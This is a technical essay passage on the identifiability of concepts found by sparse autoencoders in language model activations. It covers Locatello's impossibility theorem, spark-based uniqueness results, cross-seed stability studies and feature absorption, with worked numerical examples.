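The best-known formal version of the argument is in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies algorithms that try to recover the factors behind a set of images, such as an object's position and colour, from the images alone. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in it, and completely entangled if changing any factor changes every number.

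Their Theorem 1 concerns a list of d factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d > 1. The factors may follow any distribution with a density that is a product of one term per factor, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), which means that they are independent. Then there is an infinite family of invertible functions f, each mapping the possible values of z onto themselves, such that

∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j and almost every u

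P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every possible value u

By the first condition, z and f(z) are completely entangled. By the second, they have the same distribution.

The proof first turns any such distribution into a d-dimensional version of the round Gaussian cloud in the earlier example. It replaces each factor with its percentile, then replaces each percentile with the standard Gaussian value at that percentile. The resulting cloud is round because the factors are independent. The proof then multiplies by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, which mixes all the coordinates but leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged. Finally, it converts each coordinate back to the original scale. All the conversions act on one coordinate at a time and have nonzero slopes, so ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is a nonzero multiple of Aᵢⱼ. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, and each gives a different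 f.

Suppose two independent factors are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Converting each to a standard normal value, rotating the pair by 45 degrees, and converting back turns (0.5, 0.9) into (0.18, 0.82). Raising only the first factor, to 0.6, gives (0.23, 0.86), so both new numbers change. The new numbers are still independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

For any process that generates images from z, a different process generates the same images from f(z). An algorithm that sees only the images cannot determine which process produced them, and a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that this remains true even with infinitely many images, whereas some simple supervised methods are guaranteed to converge on the right answer.

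The idea is older than the theorem. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to separate a mixed signal into statistically independent sources, such as the individual voices in a recording of a crowded room. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is far too weak a condition to identify the sources. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) recounts that for any two variables x₁ and x₂, they constructed a function of both that is independent of x₁.

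One way to do this is to replace x₂ with its percentile among cases with the same x₁. Suppose the variables are people's height and weight. Among people of any given height, weight percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so knowing someone's height doesn't help predict their percentile. Height and this percentile would therefore count as two independent sources. But so would weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight. If independence is the only criterion, any observed variable can pass as one of the original sources.

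### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues conclude that an unsupervised method needs inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and that these must suit the data. They don't conclude that unsupervised learning must fail in practice, because their theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and the real world may have structure that a method can exploit. The theorem assumes independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

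An SAE has strong inductive biases, including a linear decoder, whereas the functions in the theorem are generally curved. In the example with two evenly spread factors, a linear decoder could not produce the same data from the entangled pair. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that rotations of the factors can't be detected in linear Gaussian models, but that non-Gaussian factors can make the solution unique. The round cloud is therefore a worst case for a linear method.

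The theorem also requires the factors to have a density, which excludes any concept whose strength is exactly zero on most inputs. SAEs are designed to find concepts of this kind, so the theorem doesn't prove that SAEs must fail. Activations built from sparse concepts can determine the dictionary under suitable conditions.

The argument about networks A and B doesn't depend on the Gaussian distribution. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two sparse concepts, and the activations uniquely determine a dictionary whose atoms are the two axes. Network B can still read the diagonal. Every successful training run therefore finds the same atoms, but the later layers may not use them.

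Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six unsupervised methods on seven image datasets. In the commentary, they report that the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Random seeds and settings such as penalty strength seemed to matter more. Reusing settings that had worked on another dataset beat picking a model at random only 59.3% of the time, and they found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports the same conclusions from over 14,000 models and eight datasets.

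These results are only indirect evidence about SAEs. The methods in the 2019 experiment had ten latents and no sparsity penalty, and they used images rather than a language model's activations. The difficulty of choosing a good run without labels applies more directly to SAEs, because an SAE's designer also has to choose the number of atoms and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

### Applying the argument to sparse autoencoders

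In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Menon, Krueger and colleagues cite the theorem and look for similar problems in language models. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages with known rules: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. They trained SAEs on the output of each transformer's first block.

The SAEs were very sensitive to their settings. Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how often the model still produced valid strings. For English, TopK SAEs scored 92% on average without normalisation, but only 0.4% when the inputs and reconstructions were normalised.

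Some latents also tracked a meaningful variable without affecting the output. In the arithmetic language, one latent was active exactly when the string needed one more expression to be complete. If the model used this latent to decide when to stop, changing it should change how many expressions the model adds. Menon and colleagues set it to zero, to its largest value and to the negative of that value. On four example prompts, which needed between one and eight more expressions, the model still added the right number every time. Changing a latent for adjectives in the English language also had essentially no effect.

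The argument predicts these failures, since a latent can help reconstruct activations whether or not later layers use it. But the model may have stored the same count elsewhere in the activation, and then changing one latent would not be enough. The experiment also didn't include a supervised search, so it doesn't show that a better direction existed at that layer.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, trace the problem to Hyvärinen and Pajunen. They warn that an SAE without further assumptions may combine several concepts in one latent, so that a researcher who tries to change one aspect of a model's behaviour also changes others. They take the poor results of SAEs against supervised methods as a sign that SAEs do combine concepts. This is plausible, but poor optimisation or too few atoms could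 produce the same results. They propose weak supervision, training on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compares the instability of SAEs between training runs to Locatello's earlier results on images. It also proves that fixing the dictionary may not determine which latents activate. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that activates at most k latents at a time can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations equally well but sometimes activates different latents.

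Suppose, for example, that the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) is twice the first atom plus the second, but it is also the first atom plus 1.41 times the third. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly with two latents, so the loss of a TopK SAE with k = 2 is the same for either. A researcher studying the second atom would find its latent active in one version and inactive in the other. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which the latents are nearly unique.

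### How many atoms would cover every direction?

The third step of the argument has a gap, because a dictionary can have more atoms than dimensions and so can include the directions of both networks. On a plane, every direction is within 22.5 degrees of one of four evenly spaced lines. Swapping along the nearest line would then give the desired answer at least 83% of the time, whichever direction the network reads.

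This strategy does not work in a space as large as a language model's. The figures below are rough geometric estimates, not published results, for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms and activations with 2,304 numbers, the size of the residual stream in Gemma-2 2B.

The cosine between a random direction and any given atom is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. If the atoms are spread out at random, the largest of n such cosines is roughly

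√(2 ln n / d) = √(2 × 9.7 / 2304) ≈ 0.09

If the activations formed a round cloud, swapping along this closest atom would give a correlation of about 0.008 with the desired readout. The signs would agree 50.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

To guarantee a cosine of at least 0.9 with every possible direction, a dictionary would need an atom within about 26 degrees of each one. Only about 0.436²³⁰³ of all directions, or 10⁻⁸³⁰, are that close to any given atom, so the dictionary would need on the order of 10⁸³⁰ atoms. The largest one that Gao and colleagues trained has about 10⁷. Even a cosine of 0.9 would give the desired answer only 80% of the time.

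Combining atoms helps, and any 2,304 linearly independent atoms can express every direction exactly. But swapping all of them would replace the entire activation. DAS avoids this problem because it can rotate to any direction once the researcher specifies the target variable.

### A model's variables are not arbitrary directions

However, a dictionary needs to include only the directions that represent the model's own variables. If a model had a million such variables, a dictionary of 16 million atoms would have ample room for them. The counting argument rules out covering every direction but leaves open whether training can find the relevant ones.

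The activations may well contain clues to that list. The argument's second step changes the later layers and leaves the earlier ones fixed, but ordinary training changes all the layers together. It adjusts the earlier layers only through their effect on the final output, which favors information that the later layers can use. If network B needed only the sum of x₁ and x₂, training would not push its earlier layers to keep the difference. The activations might then vary mostly along the diagonal, and even principal component analysis would find the right direction. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, concepts disappeared from the activations altogether when storing them would have hurt the output more than it helped.

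This is the strongest reply to the argument, because it holds even if two networks *could* have the same activations and use different directions, as long as trained networks rarely do. The dispute is therefore partly empirical. Researchers can measure how closely the structure of a model's activations matches the way the model uses them, and the answer may vary between layers and variables.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives reasons to expect a mismatch between features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, and features of the model, which its computations use. In one example, a model takes two inputs, x and y, that always fall on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. A dictionary trained on its activations might describe the curve in detail, although the model doesn't use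 it.

In another example, a layer of ten neurons approximates x². Each neuron computes a simple function of x, and the output is a fixed weighted sum of the ten results, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects it. The weights in that sum determine the direction, and the post predicts that an SAE trained on the activations would probably miss it. The prediction is plausible, but the post does not report a test, which it says would be easy to run.

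In a single small layer, a researcher could find the few directions that matter by looking at the output weights. The post therefore describes a hypothetical layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions at once, each using ten neurons. The functions must share neurons, so their subspaces overlap, which makes those directions much harder to find. A dictionary might still return latents that seem to make sense, because they would respond to inputs related to each function.

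Real networks also contain structure that their later layers don't use, such as the disconnected dimensions inside MLP layers. When an SAE is trained on those layers, its reconstruction loss counts errors in the disconnected dimensions as much as errors in the dimensions that later layers use. The problem is less clear-cut in the residual stream.

In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one critic objected that researchers should be able to see some of the relevant structure in the activations without looking at later layers. A defender of the post accepted this, and agreed that the post's case is "not a knockdown argument", but asked how a researcher could tell whether the model uses that structure. Both points seem right, because activations can provide good evidence about a model's variables without showing which of them its later layers use.

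Later layers may also combine the concepts that earlier layers store. Suppose one component of a network uses x₁, another uses x₂, and a third uses their sum. It would be useful for the earlier layers to store x₁ and x₂ separately, and a dictionary with those two atoms would describe the activations well. But it would have no atom for the sum, which lies along the diagonal. The interpretability researcher Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, makes the general point that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations.

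The entailment relation that Geiger and colleagues looked for in BERT may be a case of this kind, since its subspace split into the identities of the two words. A dictionary with latents for the words would have captured what that layer stored, even without a latent for the relation. The argument is therefore strongest when later layers compute the target variable from several stored concepts, and weaker when earlier layers have already computed it and written it along its own direction.

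Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check a dictionary against, so Nelson and colleagues propose a more modest test. Two SAEs trained independently on the same activations should learn nearly the same atoms and assign nearly the same latents to each input. They regard this as a prerequisite, since two very different dictionaries can't both be the true one. But even a dictionary that passed perfectly would be the same for networks A and B.

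## When unlabelled activations do fix the dictionary

Locatello's impossibility theorem does not cover concepts that are completely absent from most inputs. For such concepts, under certain conditions, only one dictionary can explain the activations, apart from the order and scale of its atoms. Such a dictionary is called identifiable, and unlabelled data are enough to find it. The data cannot determine the order or scale because renumbering the atoms, or doubling an atom and halving its latent, leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

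### Three atoms in a plane

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, built from three atoms, no two of which lie on the same line through the origin. If only one atom is active on each input, every activation is a multiple of one atom. The activations then form three lines through the origin when plotted, and we can read the atoms off the plot.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give a short proof that the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its atoms. Take one activation from each line, and suppose that a rival dictionary of three atoms also reconstructs each of them with a single active atom. No two of these activations can use the same rival atom, because they would then lie on the same line. So each line contains exactly one rival atom, which must be a multiple of the original atom on that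 line.

Now let two atoms be active at once, with strengths of either sign. Any two of the atoms can produce every point in the plane, so the activations fill it. Any other three directions would also reconstruct every activation with two active atoms, as long as no two of the directions are parallel, so we can no longer learn anything about the original atoms from the set of points that the activations cover.

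### The spark theorem

The general result depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent (one of them is a weighted sum of the others). In the plane, any two of the three atoms are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3.

Let D be a dictionary of n atoms, and let every activation be x = Dz, where at most s entries of z are nonzero. Suppose that

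spark(D) > 2s

and that the activations include enough varied examples of every pattern of s active atoms. Then any dictionary of n atoms that reconstructs all the activations with at most s active atoms each is the same as D, up to order and scale. The three atoms in the plane meet the condition for s = 1, since 3 > 2, and fail it for s = 2, since 3 < 4.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing two explanations of the same activation. If Dz = Dz′, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2s nonzero entries, and any 2s atoms are independent, so the difference must be zero. The dictionary therefore fixes the latents. The activations also fix the dictionary. All the activations that use the same s atoms fill an s-dimensional subspace. Any other dictionary has to reproduce the whole collection of these subspaces, and each original atom lies on the line where all the subspaces containing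 it meet.

In 2006, Aharon and colleagues proved an earlier version that applied only to rival dictionaries also meeting the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer removed that restriction.

The condition can hold even with superposition. Any d + 1 vectors in a d-dimensional space are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and the condition can hold only if s is at most d/2. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that, within that limit, almost every dictionary satisfies the condition, however many atoms it has. With 768-dimensional activations, up to 384 atoms could be active at once.

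The requirement on the data is much harder to meet. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ patterns of 40 active atoms, and Hillar and Sommer's result requires 41 random examples of each. Garfinkle and Hillar show that far fewer patterns can be enough if every atom appears in the same number of patterns and the patterns that contain a given atom have only that atom in common. Even 4,096 patterns or fewer can suffice, but their proof then requires an astronomical number of examples of each. These counts are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary, so they don't show that real training sets are too small.

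Their version also relaxes other assumptions:

- The dictionary can be identifiable even if its spark is too low. Take five perpendicular atoms and a sixth that is the sum of the first, third and fifth. The spark is 4, too low for s = 2. But if the only patterns are neighbouring pairs (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on round to 6 and 1), the activations still fix the dictionary.
- Small errors are tolerable. Below a certain noise level, the error in each recovered atom is at most a constant times the noise.
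- The learned dictionary can be somewhat too large. Suppose 100 atoms sit in a 10-by-10 grid and each input activates one row or one column. A learned dictionary of 110 atoms that fits the data must then contain at least 90 of the originals.

### Independent components

The spark theorem uses only the set of points that activations can reach. Linear independent component analysis also uses how often they reach each point. It models each activation x as Gc, where the entries of c are statistically independent and the matrix G sends different values of c to different activations. We can fix the scale by giving every entry of c a variance of 1.

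Independence alone can leave a rotation undetermined, as with the round Gaussian cloud. Comon proved in 1994 that the ambiguity disappears if at most one entry of c is Gaussian. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so together they fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2. When the first reaches its maximum of 1.41, both c₁ and c₂ must be 1, so the second must be 0. The new coordinates are therefore not independent, and an algorithm that searches for independent coordinates will reject them.

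The general reason is a theorem by Darmois. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. A rotation that mixes non-Gaussian sources therefore always leaves detectable dependence.

This result doesn't require sparsity, but it holds only when there are no more sources than dimensions. It could identify the concepts in a layer without superposition, but not a dictionary of 16,384 atoms for 2,304-dimensional activations.

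### One theorem behind both results

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) derives both results from an "intersection theorem". In this framework, concepts c come from an unknown distribution Q, and an unknown mixing function g turns them into activations, x = g(c). The researcher assumes that Q belongs to some family 𝒬 and g to some family 𝒢.

Now consider redescribing the concepts with an invertible function τ, which replaces c with τ(c). The redescription gives a rival explanation of the same activations only if it passes two tests. The redescribed concepts must still have a distribution in 𝒬, and some mixing function g′ in 𝒢 must produce the same activations from them, so that g = g′ ∘ τ. Let T(𝒬) be the set of redescriptions that pass the first test for some distribution in the family, and T(𝒢) the set that pass the second for some mixing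 function. If

T(𝒬) ∩ T(𝒢) ⊆ G

where G is a group of harmless changes such as reordering, then the activations fix the concepts up to a change in G. The theorem needs some technical conditions. In the noiseless case, the main ones are that g is continuous and never gives two sets of concepts the same activation, and that all the distributions in 𝒬 agree on which sets of concept values have probability zero. It also covers some kinds of noise.

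In linear independent component analysis, T(𝒢) contains every invertible linear map. Requiring independence and unit variance reduces the intersection to rotations and reflections, and also requiring non-Gaussian sources leaves only reorderings and sign changes. In the sparse case with spark above 2s, T(𝒢) already contains only reorderings and rescalings. The theorem thus shows which assumption rules out which alternative solutions, so an SAE designer could use it to check whether a proposed constraint would help.

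Squires and Ravikumar point out that the usual SAE does not come with this guarantee. Its designer assumes sparse latents and a linear decoder but does nothing to keep the spark above 2s. They suggest training the SAE first and checking the spark afterwards. Computing the spark exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large dictionaries, so they recommend lower bounds that are easier to compute. One standard bound uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms:

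spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ

This bound is too weak for a typical SAE. With 40 active latents, the spark must exceed 80, which the bound guarantees only if μ is below 1/79, or about 0.013. But among 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.032. The bound can certify at most 15 active latents for a dictionary of this size, even if its atoms are spread out perfectly.

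Training might also produce a high spark without it being enforced. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a result that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error has a spark above 2k. Perfect reconstruction of the training activations can't be enough to guarantee this, because three atoms in a plane can reconstruct every activation in that plane with two active latents, and their spark is only 3. Presumably the encoder must also recover every sparse code from the activation that code produces. Real SAEs don't meet the zero-error condition, since their reconstruction error is substantial.

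### The same dictionary on every run

"Identifiable" can mean that training recovers the concepts that generated the activations, or only that every training run gives the same result. Nelson and colleagues study only the second property, which doesn't imply the first. For example, principal component analysis normally gives the same directions every time, but it can't recover concepts in superposition.

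They modify the standard TopK SAE in three ways. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative. This removes the need for pairs of opposite atoms. An exactly opposite pair is linearly dependent, which reduces the spark to 2. The second adds a training penalty that pushes atoms used together towards being perpendicular, so that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

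holds with a small δ. This is a stronger, quantitative version of the spark condition. If it holds with δ < 1 for every code with up to 2s active atoms, no such code except zero can produce a zero activation, so the spark exceeds 2s. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations of atoms that pairs of real inputs activate. That makes the condition measurable, but any guarantee then covers only the distribution of activations used in training. The third change is an encoder that refines its latents over five steps, because one nearly linear step may be too crude to find the right sparse code.

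Nelson and colleagues prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct almost every activation with a small error, then their atoms and latents nearly agree, and the disagreement vanishes as the error goes to zero. The proof also needs sufficiently varied data. When they translated it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found their original assumption about variety too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

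To test the changes, they trained SAEs with different random seeds on synthetic activations made from 4,096 random atoms and on real activations from Pythia-160M. In the table, atom similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from two runs. Latent overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

| SAE | Atom similarity, synthetic | Latent overlap, synthetic | Atom similarity, Pythia | Latent overlap, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
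|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full method gives almost exactly the same dictionary and latents every time. Its reconstruction error is only 0.001, so by the spark theorem it has very probably found the true atoms as well. Part of its improvement over TopK arises because the data were generated with strengths that could be negative, which a standard SAE would have needed twice as many atoms to represent.

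On Pythia, the same method has the lowest reconstruction error, but its results agree less between runs than those of plain TopK. Allowing negative latents helps, but the other two changes undo the gain. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining problem, though they accept that 4,096 atoms may be too few. A third possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of a fixed set of atoms.

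### How far ordinary SAEs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once by their atoms and once by their encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

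Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. If a researcher's target variable corresponds to a latent like this, the random seed may determine whether the dictionary contains it.

Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents in common. The 30% figure therefore depends on how the SAEs are built and trained, but the trend with size suggests that larger dictionaries won't converge on one list of concepts.

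Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. If that is the whole explanation, the activations might still fix a single best dictionary that current training misses. The synthetic experiment makes this plausible, because standard SAEs agreed poorly there even though a true dictionary existed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give evidence for a different explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, an atom from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most atoms reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The 75% is not comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the models and layers differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the atoms, not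 the encoders.

Removing the unstable atoms had little effect on reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones to make up for their lower activity. Automatic descriptions of their latents also tended to mention superficial patterns, and 39% included the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. But the unstable atoms from each run together spanned much the same subspace as those from other runs. In synthetic data with several concepts packed into few dimensions, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual atoms.

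This is expected from the plane example. When several atoms share a plane and two can be active at once, the data determine the plane but not the individual atoms. Losing the individual atoms need not matter for a comparison with DAS, because DAS also returns a subspace, and any set of directions that spans it will do. But the shared region in GPT-2 is far too large to represent one variable. Measured by effective rank, the unstable atoms occupy about 59% to 65% of the activation space, or between 450 and 500 of its 768 dimensions. A researcher would still have to find a small subspace within that region.

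Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the latents, as Gerasimov and colleagues note in their summary of *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (Leask et al., 2025). The paper argues that SAE latents are not basic units into which a model's activity naturally divides. Gerasimov and colleagues say it also shows that researchers can merge latents from different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose cite its finding that a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on another SAE's atoms, can split latents into more specific ones.

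Agreement between seeds can't establish how many atoms a dictionary should have. The spark theorem takes that number as given. Dictionaries of 4,000 and 40,000 atoms could each be perfectly reproducible and still divide the same activations differently, and the theorem doesn't determine which division the model uses.

### Which assumptions real activations meet

No one has shown that a language model's activations satisfy the conditions of the spark theorem, and there are reasons to doubt that several of those conditions hold.

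One assumption of the uniqueness theorems is that each activation is exactly a sum of a few atoms. On activations scaled to length 1, the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia left a squared error of 0.15 to 0.18, so about a sixth of each activation's squared length was missing from the reconstruction. Some of this may come from imperfect training. But the theorems hold only when noise is limited, and nobody has shown that errors of this size are within the limit.

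Nelson and colleagues also applied a classical algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, to the trained dictionaries. It builds a sparse code by repeatedly adding the atom that best fits the remaining part of the activation. It raised the latent overlap between runs from 0.49 to 0.91 on synthetic data with AbsTopK, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.40 on Pythia. Sparse recovery evidently behaves differently on real activations than on synthetic ones built to fit the theory.

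The spark condition may fail when concepts occupy more than one dimension. If the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, and the dictionary has an atom for each day, then any three of those atoms are linearly dependent. The spark of the whole dictionary is therefore at most 3, so the basic theorem covers only inputs with a single active atom. Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker conditions might still apply if no input activates more than one day.

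Concepts that depend on each other cause a more general problem. Suppose a model has atoms for "animal" and "dog", and every pattern that contains "dog" also contains "animal". This violates both the condition that the patterns containing an atom have only that atom in common and the variety assumption of Nelson and colleagues. More than one dictionary then fits the activations, because an SAE could replace the "dog" atom with the sum of "dog" and "animal" and reconstruct every activation equally well, with one fewer active latent on each input about a dog. Such hierarchies are common in language, and they cause a known fault of SAEs called feature absorption.

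These violations may affect only part of the dictionary. An SAE may reliably recover concepts that are sparse, one-dimensional and free to occur separately, while leaving related concepts entangled. Consistent with this, many atoms reappear in almost every run on GPT-2, though their stability doesn't prove that they are the model's own concepts.

### A unique dictionary without the target variable

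Even if activations met every condition, the dictionary might not include the target variable. The theorems concern only how the activations arose, and a later layer can compute the variable from stored concepts, as network B did.

The carry in addition is a small hypothetical example. Suppose that before adding two numbers, a layer stores their ones digits using twenty perpendicular atoms of length 1. Atoms a₀ to a₉ represent the first number's digit, and b₀ to b₉ the second's. For 17 + 25, the activation is a₇ + b₅, with each atom's strength varying slightly around 1.

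These activations fix the dictionary. The twenty atoms are independent, two are active on each input, and 100 different pairs occur. Each atom appears in ten pairs, which have only that atom in common. The theorem of Garfinkle and Hillar implies that 191 sufficiently varied examples of each pair, or 19,100 inputs in all, are enough to fix the dictionary. Every successful training run with twenty atoms would return the same digit atoms, none of which is the carry.

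Now suppose that a later layer works out the carry by reading the activation along one direction:

w = Σᵢ i(aᵢ + bᵢ)

w·x is the sum of the two digits, so the layer carries when that sum is above 9.5. Another part of the model recognises the individual digits and uses them to produce the last digit of the answer.

The readout along w is 12 for the base, 17 + 25, and 7 for the source, 30 + 47. Swapping along w, as DAS could learn to do, changes the base's readout to 7 and removes the carry. It changes the strength of each digit atom by less than 0.08, so the 7 and the 5 remain identifiable and the output is 32, as the causal model predicts. Swapping the latents of all twenty atoms also removes the carry, but it replaces the digits 7 and 5 with 0 and 7, so the output is 37. Swapping only the first number's digit gives 35.

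| What the swap replaces | Digits the model recognises | Readout along w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 and 5 | 12 | 42 |
| Direction w | 7 and 5 | 7 | 32 |
| First number's digit latents | 0 and 5 | 5 | 35 |
| All twenty latents | 0 and 7 | 7 | 37 |

More data, a better optimiser or a lower reconstruction error would not help here, because the dictionary is already correct. A researcher with labels could recover w by learning a weight for each latent, since w is a weighted sum of the atoms. But this would be a supervised search that uses the dictionary as its coordinates.

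The experiments on Pythia also suggest that stability and usefulness are separate properties of an SAE. Nelson and colleagues measured how well a few latents from each of their four SAEs could detect labelled concepts. Accuracy ranged only from 0.906 to 0.909, although latent overlap between runs ranged from 0.375 to 0.631. All four scores were high, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. It also measured only detection, not whether the model used the latents.

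If an earlier layer had already written the carry along its own direction, any dictionary recovered under the theorems' conditions would include that direction.

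## Why the sparsest code can miss the variable, and what scale changes

In the carry example, the dictionary was correct but the layer had no separate direction for the carry. An SAE can also miss a variable that does have its own direction. This happens in feature absorption, when one concept implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". The wrong dictionary is then the clear optimum of the training loss.

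Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal, and a quarter of those (5% of all inputs) mention a dog. Each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the input mentions an animal, and the second is 1 if it mentions a dog. A faithful dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) for "animal" and (0, 1) for "dog". An alternative dictionary keeps (1, 0) but replaces the "dog" atom with (0.71, 0.71), which points halfway between the "animal" and "dog" directions.

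| Input | Share of inputs | Activation | Faithful latents | Alternative latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 80% | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Animal other than a dog | 15% | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Dog | 5% | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Average number of active latents | | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average sum of latents | | | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the alternative uses fewer active latents, and their values have a smaller sum. The standard sparsity penalty, L1, is proportional to that sum, so it is lower for the alternative. A TopK SAE with k = 1 also does better with the alternative, because the faithful dictionary needs two latents for a dog. An ordinary encoder can compute the alternative latents as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(1.41x₂). More data or a better optimiser would therefore make the SAE more likely to learn the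 wrong dictionary.

A researcher who inspected the first latent would probably label it "animal", but it misses all dogs, which are a quarter of the animals. A linear probe can classify every input correctly by thresholding the first coordinate of the activation at 0.5, because that coordinate is 1 exactly when there is an animal.

The gap also appears in interchange interventions. When only one input in a pair mentions an animal, that animal is a dog a quarter of the time, and swapping the first latent then does nothing because it is 0 on both inputs. We could use labels to discover that the second latent also signals an animal, but swapping both latents moves "dog" along with "animal". DAS can swap the first coordinate alone. Part of its advantage here comes from swaps that produce the activation (0, 1), which represents a dog that isn't an animal and never occurs naturally.

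### Absorption in language models

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) coined the term "feature absorption" because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one. They first trained a small SAE on activations made from four perpendicular directions. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbing dictionary when one concept occurred only together with another. Absorption doesn't require a strict implication. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both.

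They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained and released. The target variable was the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. They compared the latent and the probe by F1 score, which is 1 for a detector with no misses and no false alarms. Some latents did well, but no SAE matched the probes.

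One latent in layer 3 had an F1 score of 0.81 for "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short", where a separate latent for "short" activated instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting this latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from its atom and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction, which the SAE had merged into the atom for "short".

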